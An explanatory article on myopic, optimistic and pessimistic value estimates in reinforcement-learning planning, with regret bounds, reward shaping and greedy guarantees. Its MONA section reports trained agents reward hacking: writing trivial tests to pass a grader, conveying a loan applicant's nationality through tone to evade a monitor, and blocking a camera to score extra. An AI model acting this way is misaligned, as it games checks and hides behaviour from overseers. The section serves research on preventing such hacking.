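# Myopic, optimistic and pessimistic value estimates in long-horizon planning

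## What is a value estimate, and what makes one myopic, optimistic or pessimistic?

A value estimate is a number that an agent uses to judge how good a situation is for the future. Agents need one whenever a choice has consequences beyond the next step, as when a chess program considers a sacrifice or a doctor decides whether to order another test. The exact value is the total reward the agent would receive from then on if it made the best possible choices. Finding it usually takes too much computation, so the agent uses a substitute. Three simple substitutes are common in planning and in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. A myopic estimate counts the next reward and ignores all later ones. An optimistic estimate is at or above the exact value, and a pessimistic estimate is at or below it.

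### States, returns and the Bellman equation

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action in its current state, receives a reward (a number, negative for a penalty) and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what can happen next. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses a hole of golf as an example. The state is the ball's location, the action is the choice between putter and driver, and each stroke gives a reward of −1 until the ball is in the hole.

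The return is the sum of rewards from now on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every further step of delay:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

In the golf example γ is 1 and the return is minus the number of strokes. In a task that never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The choice of γ can also change which action is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork whose left branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and whose right branch leads to a delayed reward of 200. At the moment of choice, the delayed reward is worth 5.12 if γ is 0.4, which makes left the better branch, but 12.50 if γ is 0.5, which makes right better.

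A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and its value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s for an agent that follows it. A golfer who only ever putts needs six strokes from the tee, so that policy has a value of −6 there. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy reaches. From the tee the best play is two drives and a putt, so V* is −3. The companion quantity Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a now and playing perfectly afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

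Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

Here r(s, a) is the expected next reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability. An agent that has V* can therefore choose well by looking only one step ahead. For each action, it adds the expected next reward to the discounted expected V* of the next state, then takes the action with the highest total. This greedy choice is optimal in the long run because V* already accounts for all later rewards.

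V* is hard to compute. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation would take the fastest computers of the time thousands of years. The problem is harder still when the agent cannot see the state and has to infer it from noisy observations. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) cites a proof that the infinite-horizon discounted version of this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance.

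### Putting something else in the place of V*

Write V̂ for whatever number the agent uses instead. The greedy choice becomes the action that maximises

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′)

and the three estimates are:

- myopic: V̂(s′) = 0 for every s′
- optimistic: V̂(s′) ≥ V*(s′) for every s′
- pessimistic: V̂(s′) ≤ V*(s′) for every s′

The myopic definition specifies how to compute the estimate, while the other two only compare the estimate with V*. A myopic estimate can therefore also be optimistic or pessimistic, depending on the task. The same inequalities apply to action values. For example, *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states optimism as Q(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a), for an estimate that adds a bonus to the average of what the agent has seen so far. A bonus is an amount added in proportion to uncertainty, and a penalty is the same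 amount subtracted.

Sutton and Barto use "myopic" for an agent with γ = 0. This agent picks the same actions as one with V̂ = 0, but its objective includes only the immediate reward, so by that objective it makes no mistake. The agent with V̂ = 0 has an objective that still includes later rewards, so its estimate of zero is an error that can lead it to miss some of them.

Many papers minimise cost instead of maximising reward, which reverses the inequalities because an optimistic estimate of cost is a low one. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026), for example, studies how to reach a goal at the least expected cost, so its optimistic estimate lies below V*. When costs are written as negative rewards, as in golf, an optimistic estimate is always at or above the true value.

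### Where bounds come from

An agent that does not know V* can still be certain that a number lies on one side of it. Lower bounds are easier to find, because V* is the best value that any policy achieves, so the value of any policy is a lower bound. For example, the putting-only golfer's −6 is below the optimal −3. *Optimal Sensing via Multi-armed Bandit Relaxations in Mixed Observability Domains* (2016) suggests using the policy that always takes the highest next reward, and mentions random actions or one fixed action repeated forever as alternatives. The value of the policy that takes the highest next reward is always a lower bound, but the myopic estimate, which is zero, sometimes is not.

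Relaxing a problem, which means making it easier, gives an upper bound on its value. If every policy that was possible before is still possible, the best value can't go down. A golfer whose driver was as precise as the putter would need three strokes or fewer, so the value of that easier game is an upper bound on the value of the real one. *Optimal Sensing* relaxes its problem by removing the restrictions on when each action is available. In a cost problem, a policy gives the upper bound and a relaxation gives the lower bound, as in *Sequential Stochastic Optimization in Separable Learning Environments* (2021).

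Another way to make a problem easier is to give the agent more information. Hauskrecht's test case is a robot in a maze of 20 rooms that drifts off course on 30% of its moves and sometimes misreads the walls. If the robot always knew which room it was in, the problem would be quick to solve, and its value would be an upper bound on the real one. The best value the robot could achieve with no sensors is a lower bound, though not a very useful one, since the sensorless problem is itself intractable.

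In the extreme case, the agent knows all future chance events in advance, and *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) notes that the resulting upper bound can be quite loose. Suppose a bettor wins 1 for calling a fair coin correctly. The true value of a bet is 0.5, but a bettor who can see the future wins every time, so the upper bound is 1. The bound can be tightened by subtracting a penalty from each payoff, equal to what the bet actually paid minus what it would pay on average. For an ordinary bettor the penalty is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance. It averages zero, so it doesn't change the expected value of any policy that doesn't use future information. For the bettor who can see the future the penalty is always 0.5, which lowers the bound to the true value of 0.5. In real problems the agent has to estimate the right penalty, and the bound stays above the true value. Sometimes the penalty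 isn't worth the extra work. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) reports that the bound can work well without one, on a model of ride-sharing.

### On which side of V* does zero lie?

If no reward is ever negative, V* is at least 0 everywhere, and the myopic estimate of zero is pessimistic because it undercounts later gains. If no reward is ever positive, V* is at most 0 everywhere, and the same estimate is optimistic because it undercounts later harm. When every action has the same immediate reward, a myopic agent has no reason to prefer one over another. In golf, for example, every stroke has a reward of −1 whichever club the golfer picks.

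When gains and costs mix, zero may be too low in one state and too high in another. Samiei and colleagues have a second fork, where left pays 10 and right pays 0, then 50, then −50. With γ = 1 the right branch is worth nothing. An agent that works out two steps of consequences and puts zero after them sees 50 on the right, goes there, and runs into the loss on the third step. (An agent that looked at the next reward alone would have gone left, correctly.)

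The lower bound can still hold when rewards are mixed. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans and gets −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. It can always stand still and wait for people to bring it cans, which never drains the battery. That policy's value is at least zero, so V* is too. The myopic robot still behaves badly. It never recharges when its battery is low, because recharging gives no immediate reward and waiting gives a small one.

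In a task that never ends, the label on the myopic estimate is partly bookkeeping. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state and leaves the ranking of policies as it was. So take a task with only positive rewards and subtract the largest of them from all. Every reward is now zero or a cost, and zero has turned from a lower bound into an upper bound. The myopic agent acts exactly as before. (Golf is different because the hole ends. Add 2 to every stroke's reward and the best policy is never to finish.)

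A bound on V* can change an agent's choice of action only if it differs from state to state. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, then V* lies between 0 and 10 in every state. Using either number as the estimate everywhere adds the same amount to the value of every action. An agent that uses 10 is therefore optimistic by definition but picks the same actions as the myopic agent.

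### A wrong estimate is not a taste for risk

Optimism and pessimism concern how large an agent estimates the expected return to be, while risk preference concerns how returns spread around that expectation. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 4 and a coin flip for 10 or nothing. A risk-averse agent may take the 4 even though it knows the coin is fair and the flip is worth 5 on average. It hasn't misjudged the value, because its goal is something other than the highest expected return. A pessimistic agent does aim for the highest expected return, but it has seen only a few flips. It allows that the chance of winning might be as low as 30%, so it values the flip at 3 and also takes the 4. After seeing a thousand flips of the fair coin, the pessimistic agent switches to the flip, while the risk-averse agent still takes the 4.

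An agent can be both risk-averse and optimistic. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route gives more reward and has a lower average cost, but occasionally a guard appears there and the cost far exceeds the safety limit. The long route has a fixed, acceptable cost. An existing risk-averse method, which measures cost by the average of the worst outcomes, should have chosen the long route, but when the guard was rare enough it took neither route and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration and an overestimate of the long route's cost, which is pessimism on top of risk aversion. Their own agent also measured cost by the worst outcomes, but it explored with a bonus on its reward estimates and a matching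 reduction in its cost estimates, and it found the long route.

The distinction blurs when no amount of data would settle the value. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) considers cases where the data can only confine the value of a decision rule to a range. The planner then has to choose which function of the range's two ends to maximise, and the paper treats that choice as reflecting the planner's attitude to risk. One option guarantees a result no worse than the existing standard of care. Pessimism here is the planner's choice, and more evidence of the same kind will not remove it.

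### Four actions

A small example compares the three agents. Each agent chooses once among four actions. Each action gives an immediate reward and leads to a state from which more reward may follow. The agent knows a lower and an upper bound on the total later reward, but not its true value. Later rewards are not discounted.

| Action | Reward now | What follows (lower, true, upper) | Pessimistic total | Optimistic total | Actual return |
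|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 1, 3, 12 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2, 9, 10 | 3 | 11 | 10 |

The myopic agent considers only the immediate reward, so it takes A and gets 5. The pessimist takes B, which has the highest pessimistic total, 6, and gets 7. The optimist takes C for its optimistic total of 12 and gets 3. None of them takes D, the best action, which is worth 10. Regret is the best return minus the return the agent got, so it is 5 for the myopic agent, 3 for the pessimist and 7 for the optimist.

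All the bounds in the table are correct. The optimist chooses wrongly because C's upper bound is 9 above its true value, while D's is only 1 above. If both bounds had been off by the same amount, it would have chosen D. The pessimist chooses wrongly because D's lower bound is 7 below its true value, while B's is only 1 below. An agent with both bounds could at least have ruled out A, which is worth at most 5, while B is worth at least 6.

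Suppose the agents choose again after each has learned the true value of what followed its first action. The optimist lowers its total for C from 12 to 3 and switches to D, which it estimates at 11. It gets 10 and stays with D, since 10 is more than its estimate of 8 for B. The pessimist raises its total for B from 6 to 7 and chooses B again, because it has learned nothing about D and still estimates it at 3. After two rounds the pessimist is still ahead, 14 to 13. After three the optimist leads 23 to 21, and its lead grows by 3 every round. The myopic agent takes A each time because it doesn't use what it learns about later rewards.

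The pessimist needs to find a better lower bound for D without trying D, perhaps by improving its policy for the state that D leads to. If the bound rises from 2 to 6 before the first choice, D's pessimistic total is 7 against B's 6. The pessimist then takes D and collects 10, although its estimate was still 3 too low. With a bound of 5, D would only have tied with B. A pessimist that has already tried B and counts it at 7 needs a bound above 6 for D.

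## When does a wrong value estimate still choose the right action?

An agent uses value estimates only to compare actions, so it still chooses correctly if the best action has the highest estimate. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 7. Estimates of 110 and 107 lead to the right choice, while estimates of 8 and 9 lead to the wrong one despite being much closer to the true values. The agent can choose wrongly only if it overestimates the worse action relative to the better one by at least 3, the difference between their true values.

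An agent can rank states correctly and still choose the wrong action. Suppose it can either take a reward of 3 and stop, or take no reward and move to a state worth 4. Moving is better. An agent that estimates every state at half its true value still ranks them correctly, but it compares 3 with 2 and stops.

The less accurate of two value estimates can lead an agent to the better policy. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a chain of ten states. The best policy always moves right, past a penalty of 0.2, while a myopic agent turns left for a nearby reward of 0.1. They compared the values of the myopic policy with those of a policy that moves at random. The random policy collects less reward from the starting state, so its value there is further from V*, but its values follow the same trend along the chain as V*. The agent planned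 with half the true discount factor and used the estimate to make up for the later rewards it neglected. Of the two estimates, only the random policy's values led it to the best policy.

### Changes that leave every choice alone

Adding the same constant to every state's value doesn't change which action is chosen in a task that never ends. In a task that can end, the finished state has a value of zero because no reward follows it. Adding a positive constant to every other state's value makes continuing look better relative to stopping.

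For example, a golfer on the green can putt the ball into the hole, for a total of −1 + 0 = −1, or tap it so that it stays on the green, for a total of −1 − 1 = −2. If we add 2 to the value of every position on the course but leave the hole at 0, the green's estimated value becomes +1. Tapping then has a total of −1 + 1 = 0, which is higher than the −1 for putting, so the golfer taps forever. Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect and can make an agent stop too early.

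A harmless change can also differ from state to state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of giving a learning agent extra rewards to guide it. They proved that the best policies stay the same if the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel along any path:

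[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The discounted sum adds each later potential at one step and subtracts it at the next. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the optimal action values become Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the actions keep their ranking.

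Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change of this kind, apart from rescaling the rewards, can make a bad policy look best in some task. Such a change is therefore safe only if one knows more about the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a well-known failure in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle rode in circles, because it was rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalised for moving away. With a potential, moving away would have cancelled the reward for approaching. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a similar problem with reward functions written by language models, where a bonus that the agent collects at every step can favour longer episodes or a late finish.

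In tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Otherwise the last potential doesn't cancel, and a final state with a potential of 5 would look better than an equally good one with a potential of 0.

With the agent's own estimate V̂ as the shaping potential, the expected next reward in the shaped task is r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) − V̂(s). The last term is the same for every action, so a myopic agent in the shaped task picks the same action as a greedy agent that uses V̂ in the original task. The optimal value of the shaped task is V* − V̂, the error in the estimate. If V̂ equals V*, the myopic agent misses no future value, and if V̂ is off by a constant, it misses the same amount in every state.

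The equivalence extends to learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that an agent that starts learning with Φ as its value estimate makes the same updates as one that starts from zero and receives the shaping rewards. The proof covers agents that keep their values in a table. With neural networks, even adding a constant to the potential can affect learning, although in theory it makes no difference. Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant made shaping work measurably better.

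### What an error of ε can cost

Most estimates get the ranking wrong somewhere. Suppose V̂ is within ε of V* in every state. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that the greedy agent's regret is then at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

At a single step, the agent may overrate what follows its chosen action by up to ε and underrate what follows the best action by up to ε. Both errors lie one step ahead, so they are discounted by γ, and the chosen action can be worse than the best one by at most 2γε. The agent may make the same mistake at every step, which raises the bound on the total loss to 2γε/(1 − γ). If the agent estimates action values directly, the errors are not discounted and the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ).

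With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 2 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 198. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, V* is at most 100, so regret cannot exceed 100 and the bound is uninformative. It becomes informative when ε falls below about 0.5.

The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe the bound as quite likely loose. For most tasks it is, but in some cases an agent loses nearly as much as the bound allows. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent can either wait, for no reward, or start a job that gives a reward of 1.97 at every step forever. Starting is worth 197. The agent estimates the value of the waiting state at 198 and the value of having the job at 196, so each estimate is off by 1. It therefore values waiting at 0.99 × 198 = 196.02 and starting at 1.97 + 0.99 × 196 = 196.01. It waits, returns to the same state, and waits again, so it loses the entire 197 even though each estimate is off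 by only about half a percent.

The loss is so large because the agent keeps returning to the state where it errs. Hansson and Wahlberg (2026), in *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, prove that regret is exactly the expected sum of the one-step losses at the states the agent visits. A mistake at a state adds to regret only when the agent visits that state, so a robot's estimate can be very wrong about distant rooms without increasing regret, as long as the robot never gets near them.

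When a task has no discounting and ends when the agent reaches a goal, the bound is 2ε times the expected number of steps, which replaces 1/(1 − γ). This bound applies only if the agent eventually reaches the goal. Hansson and Wahlberg prove that it will if all errors are below ½ and each step gives a reward of −1, so that the agent should finish quickly. The limit can't be higher than ½, because if the agent overrates its present position by ½ and underrates the next one by ½, standing still looks as good as moving a step closer.

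The factor of 2 allows for overrating one action while underrating the other. An upper bound overrates both actions and a lower bound underrates both, so the errors can differ by at most ε, and the factor falls to 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the regret is then at most 99. In the job example, an optimistic agent might overrate waiting at 198, but it could not rate the job below its true value of 197. Starting would therefore total at least 1.97 + 0.99 × 197 = 197, and the agent would start.

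ε is rarely known because V* is unknown. If upper and lower bounds on V* are both available, the largest gap between them can be used instead. Hauskrecht proved that acting greedily on either bound gives a regret of at most (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) times that gap. For a gap of 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 101, slightly worse than the 99 for a known ε of 1.

Singh and Yee point out that an agent can have a small regret and still fail completely. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and γ = 0.9. An agent that never reaches the goal then has a regret of only about 0.005, because that is the discounted value of reaching it.

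### Looking further ahead before using the estimate

An agent can reduce the damage by working out the consequences of its actions exactly for H steps and using the estimate only after that. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this gives the same choices as looking one step ahead with a better estimate, namely the one that results from applying the Bellman equation to V̂ another H − 1 times. Each application multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so the regret is at most

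2γᴴε / (1 − γ)

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, print a much smaller bound. For an exact model and perfect planning, their formula is 2γᴴε / (1 − γᴴ). This is correct for an agent that carries out all H steps of its plan before it plans again, because such an agent relies on the estimate only once every H steps. Their agent takes only the first step of each plan and then makes a new one, and for that agent the denominator has to be 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 the two formulas give:

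| Steps of lookahead (H) | New plan at every step | New plan after H steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 |
| 10 | 181 | 18.9 |
| 100 | 73.2 | 1.2 |

Suppose an agent stands at the start of a road, with a prize somewhere beyond the tenth stop. Walking to the prize immediately is worth 170. The agent can wait at the start indefinitely, but once it sets off it has to keep walking. It looks ten steps ahead, and its estimates are correct except that it overrates the ninth stop by 1 and underrates the tenth by 1.

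If the agent walks at once, it reaches the tenth stop, and the total is 170 − 0.90 = 169.10. If it waits one step first, it reaches the ninth, and the total is 168.30 + 0.90 = 169.20. So it plans to wait once and then walk. An agent that follows this plan loses 1.70. An agent that replans after the first step is still at its starting point, so it makes the same plan again and never leaves. It therefore loses all 170, nine times what the smaller bound would allow.

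Replanning is still useful when the model is wrong or outcomes are random, because the agent can react to what happened. The example shows only that the stronger guarantee does not carry over.

If the agent replans at every step and γ is close to 1, the bound on its loss shrinks slowly as lookahead increases. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 230 more steps of lookahead to cut the bound to a tenth. For undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps N, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves a bound of 2Nε/H, where H is the number of lookahead steps and ε is the largest error in each update of the values. Looking ahead ten steps instead of one therefore cuts this bound to a tenth.

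### A lower bound can guarantee a minimum return

Upper and lower bounds have the same worst-case regret for a given ε, but a lower bound can give the agent something more. Let L be a lower bound that never exceeds its own one-step update:

L(s) ≤ the largest value of r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) L(s′) over all actions a

Cheng and colleagues call such an estimate improvable. In every state at least one action backs up the number L(s) with its next reward and the L of the states it leads to. The greedy agent takes the action with the highest total, so its action does too. Applying the inequality again at each new state gives, in expectation,

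L(s₀) ≤ r₀ + γ L(s₁) ≤ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² L(s₂) ≤ …

As the number of steps grows, the L term shrinks to zero and only the agent's rewards remain. The agent therefore earns at least L(s₀), no matter how far L is below V*.

The value of any policy is improvable, since following the policy for one more step gives exactly that value and the best action gives at least as much. An agent that acts greedily on the value of a known policy therefore never does worse than that policy. Efroni and colleagues proved that this guarantee also holds with deeper lookahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the guarantee fails for arbitrary value estimates.

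An agent can choose badly using a lower bound that is correct but not improvable. Suppose it can stop with a reward of 3 or enter a room. Inside, it can leave with a reward of 1 or open a door that leads to a reward of 10. The room is worth 10, but the agent's lower bounds are 4 for the room and 0 for what is behind the door. The agent enters because 4 is more than 3, then leaves with 1 because 1 is more than 0. Both bounds are correct, but the 4 isn't improvable because no action inside the room has a reward plus lower bound of at least 4. If the agent's lower bound for the room had been 1, it would have stopped with 3.

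### An upper bound turns regret into disappointment

An upper bound guarantees no such minimum. In the running example, the optimist chose C for an estimated total of 12 and received 3. The upper bound would still have been correct if the optimist had received −100.

What the optimist gets is a limit on its regret. The best possible return is at most U, so

regret ≤ U − what the agent receives

In the example, the regret is 10 − 3 = 7 and the disappointment is 12 − 3 = 9, so the inequality holds. The agent doesn't know the 10, but it knows the 12 and observes the 3, so it can tell that its regret is at most 9. If returns are random, it must compare U with its average return over many attempts. If that average reaches U, the agent knows that no policy does better.

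The pessimist gets no such signal. It chose B for a total of 6 and received 7, a pleasant surprise, while D would have paid 10. Its regret depends on how badly it underrated D. It preferred B because B's total was at least as high as D's total of 3, and it then received at least B's total. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which it underrated the best action:

regret ≤ 10 − 3 = 7

The actual regret is 10 − 7 = 3. So regret is limited by the error in the estimate for the action taken when estimates are optimistic, and for the best action when they are pessimistic.

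Over many steps, actions become paths. For an upper bound U and an improvable lower bound L, in expectation:

- optimist: regret ≤ the sum of γᵗ [U(sₜ) − rₜ − γU(sₜ₊₁)] along the agent's own path
- pessimist: regret ≤ the sum of γᵗ [rₜ + γL(sₜ₊₁) − L(sₜ)] along the best policy's path

The values at the intermediate states cancel, as the potentials do in reward shaping. The first sum equals U(s₀) minus the agent's expected return, which is at least the regret because U(s₀) is at least V*(s₀). The second sum equals V*(s₀) − L(s₀), which is at least the regret because the agent's expected return is at least L(s₀). In the running example, the first sum is again 9. The second is 10 − 6 = 4, which is a tighter limit than 7 because it uses the 6 that B guarantees.

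Cheng and colleagues prove a similar result for estimates that are too high in some states and too low in others. They count underestimates along the best policy's path and overestimates along the agent's own path. If the estimate is improvable, the overestimate term drops out.

As an agent acts, it discovers errors in its value estimates along the path it takes. This is why the optimist in the running example switched to D after one try, while the pessimist kept choosing B.

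## When is the immediate reward enough?

The action with the highest immediate reward is the best one if no alternative makes up the difference later. If it gives a reward of 5 now and the alternative gives 3, the myopic choice is right as long as the alternative's later rewards, after discounting, exceed its own by at most 2. In some tasks this always holds, because of how the task works or how someone designed the rewards. In others the myopic choice can be wrong, but the loss is bounded. An agent that plans with an inaccurate model can collect more reward by discounting later rewards more heavily than the task does.

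### Actions that do not affect later states

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of several adverts, and the choice has no effect on who visits next. The later-value term in the Bellman equation is then the same for every advert, so the one with the highest immediate reward is the best choice. This is a bandit problem, or a contextual bandit problem if the agent learns something about each visitor before it chooses.

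Often actions affect the future only a little. Let d be the largest amount of probability that a change of action can shift from some next states to others. It is 0 if actions have no effect and 1 if they can decide the next state completely. Also take the highest immediate reward available in each state, and let κ be the difference between the largest and the smallest of these. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied how much an agent with an accurate model can lose by planning too short. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate their bound, which for a myopic agent becomes

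regret ≤ κγd / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − d))]

The bound comes from comparing the myopic agent with an agent that has the best policy, when both start in the same state. While they share a state, the myopic agent earns at least as much as the other. At each step, their actions send them to different states with probability at most d, so after k steps they have separated with probability at most 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ. Once separated, the agent with the best policy can earn at most κ more per step. The bound is the discounted sum of these possible losses.

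With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10. The myopic agent loses at most 0.83 if d is 0.01, and at most 4.7 if d is 0.1.

All this assumes that the agent knows the rewards. If it doesn't, each choice affects what it knows for the next one. Suppose a greedy agent tries two adverts once each, and only the worse one gets a click. From then on the worse advert always has the higher average, so the agent never shows the better one again.

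Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when a greedy agent avoids settling permanently on an inferior action. Knowing the true average reward of any inferior action must be enough for the agent to prove that the action is inferior. For example, if the agent knows that two click rates add up to 10% and finds that one is 4%, it can infer that the other is 6%. This condition is demanding, and where it holds, almost any sensible algorithm succeeds too. Where it fails, there is some chance that the agent stays with an inferior action forever, and its expected regret grows in proportion to time. Slivkins and colleagues also show that the greedy agent succeeds if visitors are varied enough and rewards are a linear function of their characteristics, because varied visitors lead it to try different adverts without deliberate exploration.

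### Rewards that already include the future

As reward shaping with V* shows, a myopic agent chooses perfectly if the reward for each action includes the value of what follows. An overseer with foresight can supply that value. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training AI systems this way. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer scores each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and training maximises

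immediate reward + approval

for each step separately. The agent gets no credit for rewards that arrive later.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such a plan because it credits early steps with the later rewards they make possible. MONA rewards an early step only if the overseer approves of it.

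Farquhar and colleagues prove that the guarantees for greedy choices also hold for approval. The agent is optimal if approval equals the expected V* of the next state, and at least as good as an expert if approval equals the value of the expert's policy. The expert's value is safer to use. When the reward has a loophole, V* includes the reward gained by exploiting it, so approval based on V* would teach the agent to cheat. The value of the intended behaviour leaves out that gain, which makes it a pessimistic estimate under the flawed reward.

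The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary training in three tasks. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. The MONA agent got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

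In another task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher whose expenses nearly equalled her income, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the same application came from an English teacher, it wrote that the narrow margin needed careful consideration. The MONA agent didn't do this, and scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

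The third task is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and the camera is supposed to end the episode after the first box goes in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

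The approval in the grid task was perfect, because the researchers computed it from a policy that behaves as intended. When they added noise to it, fully myopic agents did the task less reliably. But even with a lot of noise, there was some longer horizon at which agents performed well without cheating. Heath replaced the perfect approval with predictions from a learned model. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had about 1,500 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to cheat.

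Approval has to be a prediction, not an observed result. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the model finish each episode and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent went back to hinting at nationality, because the frozen model responded to the hints.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests. It also keeps the agent from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it.

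### Diminishing returns

A myopic agent can also do well when its choices affect later ones, provided that a choice can make the remaining options less valuable but never more valuable. Suppose a building has six rooms upstairs and six downstairs, and there is money for two sensors. Site U covers the upstairs rooms and site D the downstairs rooms. Site M, on the stairs, covers four rooms on each floor. A myopic agent picks M first because it covers eight rooms. U or D then adds only two more, for a total of ten. The best choice is U and D, which cover all twelve.

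Let f(X) be the number of rooms that a set of sensors X covers. The function f is submodular if, for any set X contained in a larger set Y and any site x outside Y,

f(X with x) − f(X) ≥ f(Y with x) − f(Y)

A sensor adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger one that contains it. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, under this condition, k greedy choices achieve at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total. The proof also requires that f is zero when there are no sensors and never falls when the agent adds one. The guaranteed share is 75% for two sensors and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as k grows.

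To prove the bound, suppose the best k sensors cover B rooms and the agent has covered f so far. Adding all of the best sensors would cover at least B − f more. Because returns diminish, at least one of them must add (B − f)/k or more on its own. The greedy choice adds at least that much, so each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k choices the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏB. In the example, the gap starts at 12 and can be at most 6 after one choice and 3 after two. The actual gaps are 4 and 2.

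*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends the guarantee to agents that see the result of each choice before making the next. The condition is that an option's expected gain, given what the agent has seen so far, never rises as the agent sees more. Suppose half of all sensors are dead on installation. The expected gain from site U is 3 rooms at the start. It stays at 3 if the sensor at M is dead and falls to 1 if that sensor works. Since the expected gain never rises, the greedy agent's expected coverage is at least 63% of the best adaptive plan's.

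A weaker guarantee still holds when the agent can't find the best next option exactly. If each choice gets at least half of the largest available gain, it closes at least 1/(2k) of the remaining gap to the best total. The agent therefore achieves at least 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 39%, of the best total.

The guarantee fails when options are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a transmitter and a receiver cover ten rooms as a pair but none separately, and each ordinary sensor covers one room. With money for two devices, the myopic agent buys two ordinary sensors and covers two rooms instead of ten.

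### Tasks in which one step of foresight is enough

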